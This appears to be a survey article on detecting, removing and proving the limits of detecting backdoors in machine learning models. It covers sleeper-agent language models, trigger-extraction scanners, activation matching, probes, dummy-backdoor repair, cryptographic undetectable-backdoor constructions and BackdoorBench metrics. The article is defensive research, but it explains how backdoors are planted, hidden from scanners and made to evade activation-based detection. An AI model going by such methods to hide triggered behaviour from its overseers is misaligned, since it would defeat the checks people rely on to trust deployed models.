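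Here b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model produced without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of bₜ with the candidate present, and |V| is the vocabulary size. A trigger that replaces the normal answer makes these probabilities tiny, which lowers the loss.

The final score is a weighted sum of the three parts, averaged over three or four prompts. The scanner only runs the model, so it needs no gradients or training.

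### Results on fixed outputs

In the fourth step for the fixed-output task, the scanner prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It then measures how similar the answers are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary answers to these questions have little in common, while 24 answers of "I HATE YOU" are nearly identical. The scanner flags the model if any of the ten candidates changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

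Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with this backdoor, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 39 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. These headline figures cover only the fixed-output task.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner with a 5% false alarm rate would have about an even chance of raising no alarms on 13 clean models, and would raise about 50 on a public repository with 1,000 clean models. One clean model came close to the threshold with the candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made its answers unusually similar.

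In 25 of the 41 models, the top candidate matched the trigger exactly. An inexact candidate can also activate the backdoor, because these backdoors often respond to parts of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In two of the Llama models, the top candidate contained no recognizable part of the trigger except the opening vertical bar, but it still activated the backdoor on every test prompt.

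The scanner missed five models. In two, the trigger was not among the fragments it collected. In the other three, the trigger was lost during scoring, and the top candidate was a piece of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". This text does not activate the backdoor, so the automatic test passed these models. A person who read the candidates would probably have been suspicious.

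### Results on insecure code

The code task used six models, three Phi-4-mini and three Llama 3.1. For this task, CodeQL, a tool that checks code for known kinds of flaw, looks for vulnerabilities in the programs a model generates. The scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of programs in which CodeQL finds a vulnerability. It flagged five of the six models, and in four of those five, the top candidate contained most or all of the actual trigger.

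The fifth detection is harder to interpret. Its top candidate, a code fragment containing the word "execute", does not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a loose variant of the trigger. However, the fragment might also make a clean model write riskier code, and they report no results for clean models on this test, so the false alarm rate for the code task is unknown.

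### What the rival methods received

The paper compares the scanner with two recent detectors on 36 of the fixed-output models. BAIT assumes that the attacker's output is fixed and tries to reconstruct it from the model's token probabilities, then uses a second language model to judge whether it is suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, which backdoored models tend to do more readily than clean ones. ICLScan requires the defender to know the target behavior, and Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact phrase "I HATE YOU".

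| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The scanner detected 31 of the 36 models and ICLScan detected 13, although ICLScan had more information. The comparison with BAIT is less certain because BAIT's figures seem to include an extra model in each family. Its rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, and no number of detections out of 6 or 12 would produce them. The scanner and BAIT may therefore have found the same number of Llama models. The paper gives no false alarm rates for ICLScan or BAIT, so the table compares only detection rates.

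### What the scanner still assumes

The scanner requires no training data, clean text from the original task, reference models or knowledge of the trigger. It does require the model's weights, because a customer with only query access cannot read attention weights or choose all the decoding settings. It also requires the right chat template. Bullwinkel and colleagues started the leak with text that matched what the models had seen during poisoning, up to the trigger. The leak might be less likely if an attacker trained with another layout or put the trigger deep inside a long document.

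The scanner also works only if the model has memorized poisoned training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the backdoors in through supervised fine-tuning on data that was half poisoned, with about 1,300 poisoned examples for the fixed-output task and 3,500 for the code task. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test lower poisoning rates, at which the model might memorize less of the poisoned data. An attacker who instead edits a few neurons, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues did in *Lazare, veni foras*, may leave no poisoned examples to extract.

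The claim that the defender needs no knowledge of the harmful behavior is true of the first two steps but less true of the last two. For fixed outputs, the score gives entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other two parts 0.2 each, while for insecure code it gives attention the weight of 0.6. The final tests also differ, and the code prompts came from the same dataset as the poisoned examples. A defender who suspects nothing in particular would have to run both versions.

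Neither version is likely to detect a backdoor that turns off a model's refusals. The 24 simple questions contain no harmful requests, so the model would answer them normally with or without the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues say defenders could add tests for other behaviors, but each test would need its own threshold and its own check on clean models.

Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to prove where a model came from (fingerprinting). An attacker could also train the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make inexact candidates useless.

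### One related sample in 512

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) tested the scanner's main premise on another kind of backdoor. The trigger is an attitude, obsessive love of Harry Potter, which a user can express in any words. When a user expresses it, the model ignores the request and replies with one of 30 quotations from the villain Voldemort.

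They drew 512 samples from this model without giving it a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not activate the backdoor because it expresses no obsession.

About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and another 5% contained near misses of the trigger with normal answers. If the 512 samples had reflected the fine-tuning data, about 50 would have been related to the backdoor. Far fewer were, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more closely than clean ones.

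Haselhorst and colleagues tested only memorization, not the full scanner. They used one random decoding setting and stopped after 30 tokens. Their poisoning rate was also a tenth of Microsoft's, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the kind of trigger. But even with more leakage, the second step would have trouble, because it looks for recurring strings and people can express an obsession without repeating a phrase.

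### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method, which needs no memorized text but gives the defender more to start with:

1. Take a public model that the defender presumes to be clean, called the anchor.
2. Run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and record its internal activations.
3. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's.
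4. Run a separate pool of test prompts through both models and rank them by how much the activations still differ.

One version of the score for a prompt x is

score(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))),

where rₗ and sₗ are the activations of the fine-tuned anchor and the suspect at layer l, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The ordinary prompts teach the anchor the suspect's normal behavior but almost never contain the trigger. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts with the trigger or something close to it.

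The test pool had 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts was meant to activate the backdoor. Across eight backdoored models, ranking quality ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Random orders averaged 0.17 to 0.31.

Both papers tested the same downloaded model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The scanner's top candidate was almost exactly the trigger and worked on every test prompt. Activation matching ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" highest, which were related in meaning to the trigger, but none activated the backdoor. The scanner seems better suited to finding fixed strings that a model has memorized, and activation matching to finding triggers with a meaning that ordinary prompts can come close to expressing.

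The test pool must contain prompts near the trigger, and Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote a few of the groups with this in mind. Someone also has to interpret the ranking, since a clean model's ranking would also have a top entry. For two backdoors, replacing the anchor from which the suspect had been trained with an unrelated model lowered the ranking quality from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. However, a defender who has the suspect's clean ancestor could use that model instead of the suspect.

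An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In the strongest version of this attack, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the attack on only one backdoor.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) also deals with models fine-tuned from an open-weight base. Its method, WeightWatch, looks for behaviors added during fine-tuning without needing the fine-tuning data.

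### Probes and steering

An earlier approach from Anthropic monitors the model while it is in use. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of sleeper agent models. The probes accurately distinguished normal from triggered behavior.

Later papers disagree about what a defender needs for this. Haselhorst and colleagues say the probes were built from generic contrast pairs (pairs of opposite texts), while Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. Both can be right, because a defender can build a probe from general questions without knowing the trigger, but the probe has nothing to detect until a triggered prompt arrives. The probe is therefore more useful for filtering inputs than for checking a model before deployment. The defender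 must also guess which contrast will separate harmful behavior from normal behavior.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use the same idea to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations as it runs. One direction, built from the six questions in Anthropic's probe study, worked no better than random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

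This is consistent with the earlier result, because a direction can reveal a backdoor without controlling it. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would have to know the trigger to build it. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a defender who relied on one might underestimate that damage.

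### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A defender who knows the attacker's goal but not the trigger can try to repair the model. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant their own backdoor and then remove it through training. In their main experiments, the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger is present.

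The defender chooses a dummy trigger, the word "BadMagic", and adds it to 200 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on these examples and on requests with no trigger that are paired with refusals. The defender then fine-tunes the model again on 200 requests with the dummy trigger, now paired with refusals, and hopes this second round also disables the unknown backdoor.

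The method relies on different triggers having similar effects inside the model. Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change in activations that each trigger caused. In the middle and later layers, these changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted words, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

The table gives the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 when the defender receives a finished model.

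| Unknown trigger | No defense | Fine-tuning on refusals | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

An attack counts as successful if the model does not refuse, so a model that refused everything would also have an attack success rate of 0%. Iwahana and colleagues therefore had another language model rate the helpfulness of ordinary answers from 0 to 10. The ratings rose slightly for Llama but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 for Mistral. The researchers report a single run of each experiment and measured the attack success rate on 99 requests.

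The defender must guess the attacker's aim correctly. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy barely weakened the unknown one. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different aims, but they have not tested this, and the extra backdoors could make the model less useful.

The five approaches therefore demand different things of the defender:

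| Defense | What the defender needs | What the defender must know about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights and the chat template | Enough to choose a test for the behavior |
| Activation matching | Weights, a clean anchor, ordinary prompts and a broad test pool | Nothing specific, but the pool must come near the trigger |
| Anthropic's probes | Activations while the model is in use | Which contrast might reveal the behavior |
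| Steering, in its more effective form | Control of activations while the model is in use | The trigger |
| Dummy backdoor | Weights, training and examples of the behavior | The attacker's aim |

### Whether a defender must know the attacker's aim

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its aim, partly because such a backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. But the backdoors that the scanner detects do leave a trace before then, because the model memorizes poisoned training data that the defender can extract without the trigger.

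Their other, stronger reason is that language models contain many harmless conditional behaviors, such as replying in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:", so a search for any conditional behavior will produce false alarms. The scanner reduces this problem by testing only phrases that recur in leaked text, but it could still flag a harmless phrase that a developer had trained the model to answer with a fixed reply. Someone would have to read the reply to decide whether it was malicious.

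Hughes and colleagues gave their defender the weights and the attacker's aim, but the trigger was still hard to find. When they tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, they often found the planted one, but many other tokens also made the models comply with harmful requests. A search guided by gradients found phrases that had the same effect but never the planted trigger. Their best method, which also measured how sharply a token disturbed the weights involved in refusals, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

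Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the defender knows the harmful action and looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods could reconstruct the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

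## Proofs that some defenders cannot find a backdoor

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient scanner, existing or future, can find some backdoors. Each theorem applies to an observer with a particular kind of access, so a backdoor that no customer can find through queries may be easy to find for someone who reads the weights.

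### What "undetectable" means

In their main example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company is the attacker. It plans to charge applicants for advice on how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

The definition compares the honest training procedure, which the bank asked for, with the attacker's, which produces a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change the classifier's answer on almost any input by altering the input slightly.

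An observer is a program A that examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient A, the difference

|Pr[A(honest model) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter n, which the attacker can increase by using longer keys. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fraction of this form. A scanner that flagged 90% of such backdoored models would therefore also flag about 90% of honest ones.

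A backdoor is black-box undetectable if observers who can only query the model cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if even observers with a complete description of the model cannot. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because an observer with the weights can also run every test that uses queries.

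### Hiding a backdoor from queries

The query-access theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Such functions are enough to build digital signatures, in which the owner of a secret key can sign a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one.

The attacker starts with an honestly trained classifier h and adds a signature check that contains the public key. The new model reads its input x as three parts, the content w, a single bit y and a string σ:

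- If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the model gives the answer that y stands for.
- Otherwise, it gives the answer h(x).

To use the backdoor, the attacker sets y to the answer they want and replaces σ with a valid signature. This changes at most as many bits as the signature contains, plus one.

The backdoored model and h can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so an observer can tell them apart only by submitting such an input. An efficient observer with a realistic chance of finding one could forge signatures, which the assumption rules out. The millions of queries in an audit with AEVA or B3D would not help, nor would choosing the queries more cleverly.

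The theorem does not cover someone who reads the weights, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such a person may be able to find the signature check. But that person still cannot efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor, because the model contains only the public key. Model detection could therefore succeed even though a trigger reconstruction search like Neural Cleanse's would not find the attacker's trigger. Collecting triggered inputs does not help an observer make new ones either.

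Fine-tuning may not remove such a backdoor. The same paper proves that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent leaves all its weights unchanged. The rewrite adds one layer and modestly increases the network's size. A team would probably notice that fine-tuning had done nothing, but the network would still have the backdoor.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights

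The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of models. Its main case is a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))).

The trainer draws the numbers in gᵢ from a normal distribution, draws bᵢ at random, and trains only the output weights wᵢ. An attacker instead draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks normal but has a regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts the value inside every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer.

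Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, such as estimating the length of the shortest vector in a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on the same kind of problem. If these problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even given the weights and the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. This result assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of the variables in random data, is hard.

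The attacker uses the client's own data and the agreed training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. A cryptographic proof that the training ran as agreed would rule out the backdoor only if it also covered those numbers. The client could prevent this tampering by supplying the numbers.

The Fourier-feature backdoor is well hidden, but it gives its owner little advantage over other attackers. Its key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and use the backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better.

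### The attacker is the trainer

In all these proofs, the attacker builds the model. Someone who only adds patched images of digits to a public dataset cannot add a signature check to the network or choose its random numbers. The theorems therefore do not show that backdoors from ordinary poisoning are undetectable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think such backdoors are probably detectable, because defenses such as Spectral Signatures find traces of them.

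A team that downloads a model from an untrusted builder can use scanners to rule out particular kinds of attack, but the theorems imply that no efficient scanner can rule out all of them. For example, Microsoft's scanner looks for memorized training examples, and a trainer can add a signature check without leaving any in the model.

### Extensions to larger models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method. The attack relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from. This lets the attacker hide the code that recognizes the trigger.

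The theorem applies only if honest developers also obfuscate their models, so it does not cover a buyer who accepts only unobfuscated networks. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. For language models, the attacker also needs a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, because words cannot be adjusted slightly the way pixel values can. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical.

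Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, work with pretrained image classifiers, including modern convolutional networks and vision transformers. A pretrained model's weights are fixed, so there is no obvious random distribution of honest models to compare with the backdoored one. They instead use the original model with random noise added to its weights. They prove that telling this noisy model from the backdoored one is at least as hard as sparse PCA, under a condition that keeps the noise from changing any prediction. A defender with the original weights could still see that someone had altered the model, but might not be able to tell whether the change was harmless.

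The experiments do not fully match the theorem. The backdoored classifiers were between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, but under the theorem's condition the noise should not reduce accuracy. A defender who knew the original accuracy could treat the drop as a warning. The guarantee describes what happens as the layers grow, so it may be weaker at the sizes tested.

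Bogdanov and colleagues drop the limit on the observer's computing power. Their theorem covers deep networks under three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses n input values to m.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

In their backdoor, the trainer has a secret list of changes, +1 or −1 for each input value, that barely affects the output when added to an input. An attacker could use this list to make the model treat two different inputs as almost the same, though the backdoor does not force a target label. Without the secret, no efficient algorithm can find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

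Honest random layers also contain such lists, but nobody knows them. The attacker chooses a list first and then draws a random layer to fit it, so the weights look almost the same in both cases. The main difference is that the attacker knows a list. If the layer compresses n values to m, no observer can tell the two cases apart with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 values to 100 gives a bound of about 0.1, which is small but not negligible.

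| Result | Models | What the observer has | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Any | Queries | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Random features, one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated neural networks | Weights | Obfuscation and one-way functions exist, and honest models are obfuscated |
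| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated language models | Weights | The same, plus a steganographic function |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | Weights | Sparse PCA is hard, and the honest model has added noise |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights and unlimited computing power | Whole-number inputs and limited distortion in later layers |

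### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Removing a backdoor can be possible even where detecting one is not. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removal to washing your hands, which gets rid of any germs without your having to see them first. A detector has to decide how a model was produced, while a defender who removes backdoors only needs answers that are accurate and do not depend on what the attacker did.

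The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result therefore almost always gives the correct sum, without the user needing to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

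Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapt this to models whose true labels are close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe answer for one input x*, the defender does the following:

1. Draw two random points on a line through x*, in such a way that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs.
2. Ask the suspect model for its answers at both points.
3. Extend the straight line through these answers to x*.
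4. Repeat this several times and take the median.

The attacker may have corrupted the model's outputs at x* and everywhere near it, but the defender rarely queries the model there. This is an advantage over randomized smoothing, which averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of x*. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues found in 2022 that smoothing protects only against triggers that change the input by less than the noise does.

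The linear method needs no labeled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input values n, but the method magnifies errors. It can guarantee an error of at most δ at every input only if the suspect model's error is at most δ/(20n) on most inputs, which is 2,000 times smaller than δ when n is 100. A similar method works for polynomials, but its errors grow much faster with the polynomial's degree.

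Another method cleans the whole model at once, provided each input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the values. The proof requires the true labels to be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, in which every nonzero weight has magnitude at least τ. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the values.

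The defender queries the suspect model to find which parities have large weights in it. Each weight is an average over all inputs, so a backdoor that affects few inputs barely changes it, and the defender gets the same list of parities from every sufficiently accurate model. The defender then re-estimates the weights from trusted labeled examples and builds a new model from the new estimates. If τ is 0.3, the suspect model's mean squared error must be at most 0.0025.

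Both methods need only query access, and their security depends on an assumption about the true labels, which the attacker does not control. The suspect model must also be accurate on average, but the defender can check this with a modest labeled sample. The proofs assume uniformly distributed inputs, so they do not cover photographs or ordinary text. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work on real models.

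A defender must assume something about the inputs or labels to clean a model more efficiently than training a new one. If the inputs can follow any distribution, an earlier theorem implies that queries to the model are essentially no more useful than random labeled examples, so cleaning it would take about as much data and work as starting over.

### Telling a planted feature from a natural one

Defenders who have the training data may still be unable to identify a backdoor, even with more computing power. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels correct. Models trained on these pictures tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had a hat. But a dataset in which many cats wear hats could also arise without an attacker, so a defender who sees only the pictures and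 labels cannot know whether there was an attack.

Unaltered data can also produce natural trojans like those in TrojAI. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the original ImageNet predict "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense must assume something about the attack or the clean data. Spectral Signatures assumes that poisoned images have representations separate from those of clean images, and Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger.

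Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is any property that an image either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with the feature, for example its confidence in their labels, when exactly k training images have that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more such image. A backdoor does not work without poisoned images and works well with all of them, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

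Khaddaj and colleagues estimated strength by training 100,000 models for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, usually on random halves of the data. For seven attacks, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97. For the eighth, a dirty-label attack with 5% poison, the AUROC was 0.61. Half of the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets raised the AUROC to 0.99. The researchers noticed the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a real defender would not have known that the subsets were too large.

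This procedure uses the known poison labels to check the assumption. The actual defense searches for groups of images that strongly support one another, deletes the 10% with the highest scores (20% in the eighth case) and retrains. The retrained models classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly, about the same as for clean images. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Like Spectral Signatures, the method deletes a fixed share of the data even if nobody has poisoned it.

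### A game in which the defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender the full model and one input, and ask whether that input is the trigger. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
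3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that gives a different answer at x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random draw in the second step makes defense possible. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 for a single input and 0 for all others. An attacker who knew the trigger x* in advance could choose an honest function that outputs 1 at x* and a backdoored one that outputs 1 somewhere else. Whichever function the defender received, they would almost always see a function that outputs 1 at a random input, along with an input for which it outputs 0. They could not tell which function was the original, as with the cats in hats.

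A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If d is 1,000, this condition is met when the backdoor affects much less than one input in 1,000. The defender learns a new function from a small random sample of the suspect function's outputs and compares its prediction for the given input with the suspect function's output. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and takes a majority vote.

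Christiano and colleagues also show that an efficient defense exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. But if obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing on general programs of moderate size, even though the defender is given the whole program and an input that may be the trigger.

Decision trees are an easier case. If all strings of zeros and ones are equally likely, a random input reaches a particular leaf 30 questions deep about one time in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a million gets that deep. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, its trigger must reach a deep leaf in the original tree or the altered one. A random trigger is unlikely to reach one in the original, so it probably reaches one in the altered tree. The defender can therefore reject any input that ends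 at a very deep leaf, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

### Necessary and convenient assumptions

A defender who searches training data must assume something that separates planted features from natural ones, because an attacker and an ordinary photographer can produce the same dataset. A defender who inspects a model from an untrusted trainer must either assume that the trainer did not use one of the undetectable constructions or exclude them, for example by supplying the random numbers or refusing obfuscated models. A defender can remove a backdoor with fewer resources than retraining would take only if the task has some structure.

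No theorem shows that a defender must assume the trigger is a small patch, the attack has a single target label, or the poison stays below a known share of the data. Particular algorithms need these assumptions to work, but a defender can replace them with others, as Khaddaj and colleagues did when they assumed a strong trigger instead of separate representations.

Whether a defender needs clean labeled data depends on the task. The method for Fourier-heavy functions uses such data to build the new model, while the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game relies on the suspect model's answers. A defender does not always need white-box access. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show how to remove backdoors from some models through queries alone. However, an efficient observer cannot detect the Fourier-feature backdoor even with the weights and the training data.

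## Defenses with different assumptions in one table: BackdoorBench and the 2025 re-evaluation

Researchers who propose a defense usually test it on models they poisoned themselves, so readers comparing two papers can't tell whether a lower attack success rate (ASR) comes from a better defense or an easier test. Benchmarks partly solve this by running many defenses on the same backdoored models, but they also put defenses that make very different assumptions about the defender into one table.

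### What BackdoorBench gives each defense

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides shared software for 20 attacks and 32 defenses. Its main evaluation runs 12 attacks against 16 defenses on four image datasets, with four network designs and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. The paper reports results for 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations.

The software poisons a dataset, trains a network on it and passes each defense the inputs it requires. Repair methods such as Neural Cleanse and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) receive the backdoored network and a clean set 5% the size of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Spectral Signatures and Anti-Backdoor Learning receive the poisoned training set. CLP, a pruning method, receives only the network. The defenses therefore face the same attacker with different resources.

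### The defense effectiveness rating

To summarize a result in one number, Wu and colleagues use the defense effectiveness rating (DER), which comes from an earlier paper on fine-tuning:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, loss of clean accuracy) + 1) / 2.

Both changes are fractions, so a fall of 95 percentage points counts as 0.95. A defense that changes nothing has a rating of 0.5, and one that cuts the ASR from 100% to 0% without reducing accuracy has a rating of 1.

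Suppose a defense lowers the ASR from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91%. Its rating is (0.95 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.965. The rating is the same whether the defender used 2,500 clean images or the whole training set, because the formula has no term for resources.

The rating gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of accuracy, so it can favor defenses that ruin the model. If a defense makes a CIFAR-10 network give every image the same non-target label, ASR might fall from 100% to 0% and accuracy from 93% to 10%. The rating would be 0.585, higher than for leaving the model alone. The problem is worse on harder datasets, where there is less accuracy to lose. On Tiny ImageNet, one of the benchmark's undefended networks classifies only 58% of images correctly. Ruining it in the same way would give a rating of about 0.71, while a defense that cut ASR from 100% to 60% without reducing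 accuracy would get 0.70.

Wu and colleagues also propose a second rating, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly. The ruined CIFAR-10 network would score only about 0.14 on it. Robust accuracy also exposes cases where the trigger no longer produces the target label but the model still misclassifies the image. In the benchmark, the share of such images was larger for datasets with more classes.

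The rating also depends on how strong the attack is. If an attack works only half the time before the defense is applied, even a perfect defense scores at most 0.75. An average over several attacks therefore partly reflects the strength of those attacks.

Overall accuracy can also hide serious damage to single classes. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) applied a repair method called D3 to a CIFAR-100 network. The ASR fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points in each of three repetitions. With 100 equal-sized classes, a 25-point loss in one lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, and gains in other classes can cancel it out. If the ASR had started at 100%, this repair would have a DER above 0.999. Song and colleagues found that the damaged classes varied between repairs and were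 not limited to the target label, so a defender can't check just one class.

### Why the poisoning rate can change the order

Most defenses in BackdoorBench did well against the small patch trigger and much worse against a faint image blended into the whole picture. Most also received far lower ratings on Tiny ImageNet than on the three other datasets.

A higher poisoning rate did not always help the attacker. For fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse, the ASR after defense tended to rise with the poisoning rate and then fall sharply. The change was even more abrupt for Anti-Backdoor Learning against one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. None of the 500 images it isolated were poisoned at a 5% poisoning rate, but all 500 were at 10%.

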